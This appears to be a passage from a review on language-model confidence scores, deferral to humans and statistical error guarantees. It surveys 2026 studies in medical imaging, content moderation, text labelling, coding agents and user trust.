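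ProbeGuard adds two other scores. One measures whether the eight written justifications support one another. The other comes from retrieving documents that argue against the answer and having the model answer again. Across three question sets, the model changed wrong majority answers in 14.0–26.5% of cases and right ones in 3.3–5.5%. On the unanimous exam questions, the two scores together had an AUROC of 0.685, compared with 0.680 for token confidence alone. Combining all three raised it to 0.730, so token confidence and the other two must miss partly different errors. The retrieval test is slow, though, taking a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 seconds to generate the answers.

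### Medical deferral

Deferral suits medicine because a clinician is often available to take the doubtful cases. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models that read images whether brain scans showed a tumor or other gross abnormality. They used 1,206 image slices from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumor, and 2,682 slices from healthy volunteers. The models stated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers tried every possible threshold for deferral and chose one after seeing the results.

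Even with that advantage, no threshold for any model gave an error rate of 5% or less on the patients' scans. When the limit was raised to 10%, Gemma 4 12B could keep 24.4% of the slices, and no other model could keep more than 2.5%. Some of these errors may come from the labels, because an earlier annotation project had marked any treatment-related change as positive, and a model might reasonably not call such a change a tumor or a gross abnormality. But four models also failed to meet the 5% limit on a subset limited to slices with large lesions and slices that were clearly unaffected.

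The relation between confidence and correctness also reversed between the two groups of people. Let c be the confidence and z be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let q be the share of "tumor" answers, μ₁ and μ₀ the average confidence in "tumor" and "no tumor" answers, and a₁ and a₀ the accuracy of those answers. Then

Cov(c, z) = q(1 − q) · (μ₁ − μ₀) · (a₁ − a₀) + within-answer part

The within-answer part is positive if the model is more confident in a given answer when that answer is right. It was almost zero for Gemma 4 12B, whose confidence averaged 0.97 on "tumor" answers and 0.905 on "no tumor" answers, whether they were right or wrong. Among healthy volunteers, every "tumor" answer is wrong and every "no tumor" answer is right, so a₁ − a₀ is −1, and the correlation between confidence and correctness was −0.82. Among patients, "tumor" answers were right more often than "no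 tumor" answers, and the correlation was positive.

A developer could therefore do about as well by ignoring the confidence scores. With 20% errors allowed, the best threshold for Gemma 4 12B kept 48% of the patients' slices, while accepting every "tumor" answer would have kept 52%. Testing only on healthy people would have misled a developer choosing a model. InternVL2.5 8B met the 5% limit on the healthy volunteers without deferring anything, because it reported a tumor on only about 4% of their slices, but it missed more than half of the patients' positive slices.

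*ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026) used a language model's calibrated stated confidence to decide which lung nodules the model could classify as benign or malignant, and passed the uncertain ones to a neural network trained on scans. The language model handled 76.5% of the cases, and the combined system had an AUROC of 0.92 for malignancy.

However, the language model received text descriptions instead of the scans themselves. These were based on radiologists' ratings of features such as the nodule's margin and texture, so experts had already interpreted the images. The result is good evidence that stated confidence can support routing once experts have described a case, but it provides little evidence about triage of unread scans. Routing also helps only if the second model does well on the cases it receives, which are likely to be the hard ones.

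### Content filters and automated labels

Moderation systems handle too much material for people to read all of it, so they mainly need a good order for review. For Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, six general-purpose models classified about 1,400 items from seven safety datasets, half of them harmful. Sending the least confident half to a human reduced the error rate on the other half for every model:

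| Model | Error rate on all items | Error rate after review of half | Share of errors sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32% | 24.7% | 62% |

A random half would contain 50% of the errors, so even OLMo's weak ranking helps. The main defence of imperfect scores is that a score far too inaccurate to let a system run unsupervised can still be useful for deciding what people read first.

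For all six models, token confidence ranked answers best and stated confidence was better calibrated. On this evidence, a developer should order a review queue by token confidence. If neither score is corrected, stated confidence would be the better one to show a moderator. However, dividing the log-odds behind token confidence by a fitted constant reduced its ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing the ranking.

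Average calibration can also hide which kind of mistake a model makes. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless items as harmful. Its ECE was 0.030 on harmful items but 0.730 on harmless ones, so a confidence threshold that works for one kind fails badly for the other.

People who review only low-confidence items can't catch confident errors. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured how often safety classifiers were wrong with confidence above 90%, and found that some of the most accurate classifiers made these errors considerably more often than a better-calibrated one. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) describes a related case, in which models grading clinical answers could abstain. Physicians abstained more often on harder questions, but the models rarely abstained, so their wrong grades were usually not flagged for a physician to check.

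Researchers who use models to label text often drop the low-confidence labels and assume that the rest are more reliable. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) tested part of this assumption by checking whether models agree more when they are confident. Seven models from different companies scored 1,946 corporate earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk. The average rank correlation between two models' scores was 0.52. It fell to 0.48 when both models were at or above their own median confidence, and to 0.33 as the confidence cutoff rose. About 30% of the scores came with a confidence of exactly 0.80.

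The drop may not mean that confident scores are worse, because a filter can leave a group of more similar calls, and a narrower range lowers a correlation even if the errors stay the same size. But a narrower range doesn't explain why a model's confidence was also almost unrelated to how far its score was from the other models' average. The study shows that confident models don't agree more, but it can't show whether they are wrong more often because it has no correct scores to compare with.

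Some of the disagreement was over what the question meant. In one call where executives discussed import tariffs, OpenAI's model rated the political risk at 0.75 because of the tariffs, while Alibaba's mentioned the same tariffs and rated it at 0. Both could be confident in their own reading. In another task, the models had to divide a count of specific terms by the total number of words, and their word totals ranged from about a tenth of the true count to more than twice it. Using the true count raised the average correlation from 0.23 to 0.47, far more than any confidence filter did.

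In Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, human labels were available, and filtering made a result less accurate. GPT-5-nano rated about 4,000 sentences from the US central bank's meeting minutes by whether they favoured tighter monetary policy. The researchers then estimated how strongly this stance went with changes in consumer prices:

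| Labels | Estimated slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.0855 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5-nano, all sentences | 0.0477 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5-nano, confidence above 90 | 0.0261 | 0.40 |

The t-statistics imply standard errors of about 0.005 to 0.009, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. A plausible cause is that confidence tended to be higher for some kinds of sentence than others, so keeping only high-confidence sentences changed the mix. The result comes from one model and only 37 documents, so the size of the effect may not generalize, but the same kind of shift could occur in any dataset.

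Wang, Deng and Yang also tested eight models on 14 measures and found stated confidence badly calibrated throughout. Platt scaling reduced ECE to about 0.03 but moved nearly all the scores close to the average accuracy. They call this "resolution collapse" and prefer temperature scaling, the division by a constant that Hu used. That preference seems wrong, because Platt scaling usually has the lower Brier score as well in their own results. With a positive slope, it also keeps the scores in the same order. The scores end up close together mostly because the original confidences contained little information.

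### Agents that predict their own success

For an agent, the useful prediction is usually whether a whole task will succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of each model could read the code but not run it, and estimated the chance of success before the attempt and again after seeing the finished change:

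| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The models are clearly very overconfident, but the differences in AUROC are unclear because each confidence interval spans about 0.25. Strikingly, though, seeing the finished work didn't help any of the models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change raises the reviewer's confidence. Telling the second copy to look for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE from 0.42 to 0.30, but Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates lowered it to 0.01, so for this model the new prompt only shifted the scale of the estimates.

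Agreement among the three models was misleading. Before the attempts, they all made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. Kaddour and colleagues also note that when the estimates before and after an attempt differ, the more cautious one is usually right. This is weak evidence for trusting cautious estimates in general, because most attempts failed, so a low estimate would usually have been closer to the truth regardless of its basis.

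*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found the same overconfidence in GPT-5.1 agents on five sets of tasks, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66. Asking agents for more detailed reports of uncertainty may also slightly lower their success rate. Averaged over five models, the rate was 28.6% with the simplest method and 27.0% with the most elaborate one.

Newer agents that complete more of their tasks will look better calibrated even if their confidence estimates never change. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) found this pattern in 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 at every size, and calibration improved mainly because the larger models' accuracy was closer to their stated confidence.

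Training can also help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded agents for accurately predicting whether the whole attempt would succeed, which reduced the ECE from 0.42 to less than 0.12 on simulated household tasks. The trained agent could recognize from its first step which tasks it would fail, but was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such a score suits a system that decides at the start which tasks to give to a human, but is less suited to stopping an attempt that has gone wrong.

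### Showing confidence to people

The benefit of showing users a system's confidence depends on what they do with it. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this, in which 5,151 US adults saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or a blood pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong, some of them seriously. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Some participants saw no indicator, some saw sources, and others saw a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or wording that conveyed confidence.

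On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 and those labeled low-confidence at 3.62. This difference is small, but the label affected ratings about as much as correctness did (3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones). Because the researchers assigned the labels at random, the experiment measures how people react to a label, not whether an informative one would help them.

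Once participants learned whether the answer was right, its correctness had a very large effect on their trust, and the type of indicator no longer had any. Trust fell most after wrong answers given with high confidence. Some of that larger fall may reflect the higher trust people started with, but it still gives developers a reason to avoid inflated confidence scores.

People also understood the numbers in different ways. In interviews with eight users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer and it didn't need checking again, so even a perfectly calibrated score of 85% would mislead that person. In a separate survey of 1,000 US users, 79% said it was important to know when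 a chatbot was unsure about health, but asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer.

Displayed confidence can also affect people's confidence in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 participants made decisions with advice from an AI system. They were more confident in their decisions when the system's certainty was high. This effect was about four times as large as the effect of the advice being correct (partial η², a measure of the share of variance an effect explains, was 0.12 against 0.03).

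Deferral has the same weakness if the reviewer sees the model's answer first. Wang and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which physicians who saw wrong suggestions from a language model were 14 percentage points less accurate in their diagnoses, even though they had training in AI and could choose whether to consult the model. Reviewers may therefore miss some of the errors flagged for them. In the earlier example, if they overlooked a quarter of the errors they received, they would correct 126 errors instead of 168, whichever score was used for flagging.

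A single confidence score can't describe every way an answer can be wrong or incomplete. For the 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. They graded the answers on five criteria, one of which included how well the chatbot communicated uncertainty. Many answers were accurate, but some gave outdated figures as current, and several applied the rules of one part of the UK to all of it. Such an answer can be right for a reader in England and wrong for one in Scotland. Either reader could learn which case applied from a sentence naming the country, but not from a 90% confidence label.

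### Guarantees and their assumptions

Statistical methods can also limit the error rate without requiring calibrated scores. The best known are conformal methods. In the basic version, a researcher takes n questions with known answers and records the score of each correct answer. For a new question, the system returns every candidate answer that scores no worse than a cut-off. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking of all the correct answers' scores. The researcher can therefore set the cut-off at a rank that ensures the returned set contains the correct answer at least, say, 90% of the time.

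This is not quite what selective answering needs. The 90% covers all questions together, so the error rate can be much higher among the questions for which the set contains a single answer. Related methods limit the error rate among only the answers that a system gives. Shen used one of them, the Clopper–Pearson bound. If k of the n test answers above a threshold are wrong, the bound is the error rate r at which so few errors would be unlikely:

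P(k or fewer errors in n answers, if the error rate is r) = δ

With δ = 0.05, the true error rate is below r in at least 95% of such tests. A developer who chooses the best of several thresholds has to divide δ by the number of thresholds compared, since one might look good by chance.

Suppose 16 of 200 answers above a threshold are wrong, an error rate of 8%. The upper bound on the true error rate is about 12% if the threshold was fixed in advance and about 15% if it was chosen as the best of 20. With 160 errors in 2,000 answers, the bound for the best of 20 falls to just under 10%. Guaranteeing a low error rate therefore requires many marked answers. With 200 per task, Shen could not guarantee a 10% limit for any of the 22 combinations of model and task, and could guarantee a 20% limit for three.

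A weak score reduces how many questions the system can answer, but it doesn't invalidate such a guarantee. Nor does a guarantee prove that the score was useful. In two of Shen's three successes, the model was wrong on 8% and 12% of all questions, so it would have met the 20% limit by answering everything. The score was needed to meet the limit only for Qwen2.5 14B on TruthfulQA, where the overall error rate was 21.5%. The method accepted 43.6% of that model's answers, and 14.2% of those were wrong.

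ProbeGuard's main guarantee has the same problem. It capped the error rate at 15%, but only 13.4% of the unanimous answers were wrong to begin with. The score did reduce the error rate to 9.0% among the 55% of unanimous questions that the system answered. With more marked answers, the method could also guarantee a 10% limit, but only for 22% of those questions.

All these guarantees assume that future questions come from the same distribution as the marked ones. Shen tested a case where they don't, setting thresholds on school science questions with a 20% limit and then using them on TruthfulQA. All five models went over the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Recalibrating the scores for the new task brought Gemma 3 12B from 12.6 points over the limit to 0.9, but Llama 3.1 8B stayed about 30 points over, because its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

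A guarantee that is valid for a threshold on one dataset may not hold on another if the mix of cases changes. In Hu's balanced data, Gemma 2 9B flagged 92.5% of harmful items and 27.2% of harmless ones, so 77% of its flags were correct. If only 1% of a site's posts were harmful and the model flagged harmful and harmless posts at the same rates as before, about 3% of its flags would be correct.

Mixing different kinds of question in the marked set doesn't solve this. When Wang and colleagues calibrated ProbeGuard on two medical question sets together, they could guarantee nothing, because the two sets had different error rates. A guarantee for a mixture can also hold while one group does much worse than average. For example, a 10% limit on the error rate across all patients allows a 30% error rate for a group that makes up a tenth of them, as long as the rate for the others stays below about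 7.8%.

The marked answers also have to be independent and correctly labeled. Two thousand answers about 50 news stories contain much less information than 2,000 independent answers, because one misunderstanding can affect every answer about a story. One misunderstanding can likewise affect many steps of an agent's task. If the answer key is wrong, the guarantee limits disagreement with the key rather than actual errors. Any change to the model or prompt can also change the scores, as Kim and Kang found when they moved a recalibration function between prompts.

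In moderation and security, people may also adapt to the threshold. If a filter blocks someone's post, they can reword it until it passes, so the posts that pass stop resembling the ones in the test. Adding more marked answers from before the filter's launch does not protect against this.

Developers can detect many of these failures only by checking some of the answers that pass, because human review of flagged answers doesn't show how many errors the score misses. If a random sample of 300 accepted answers contains no errors, developers can be 95% confident that the error rate among accepted answers is below 1%, at least for the week they took the sample.
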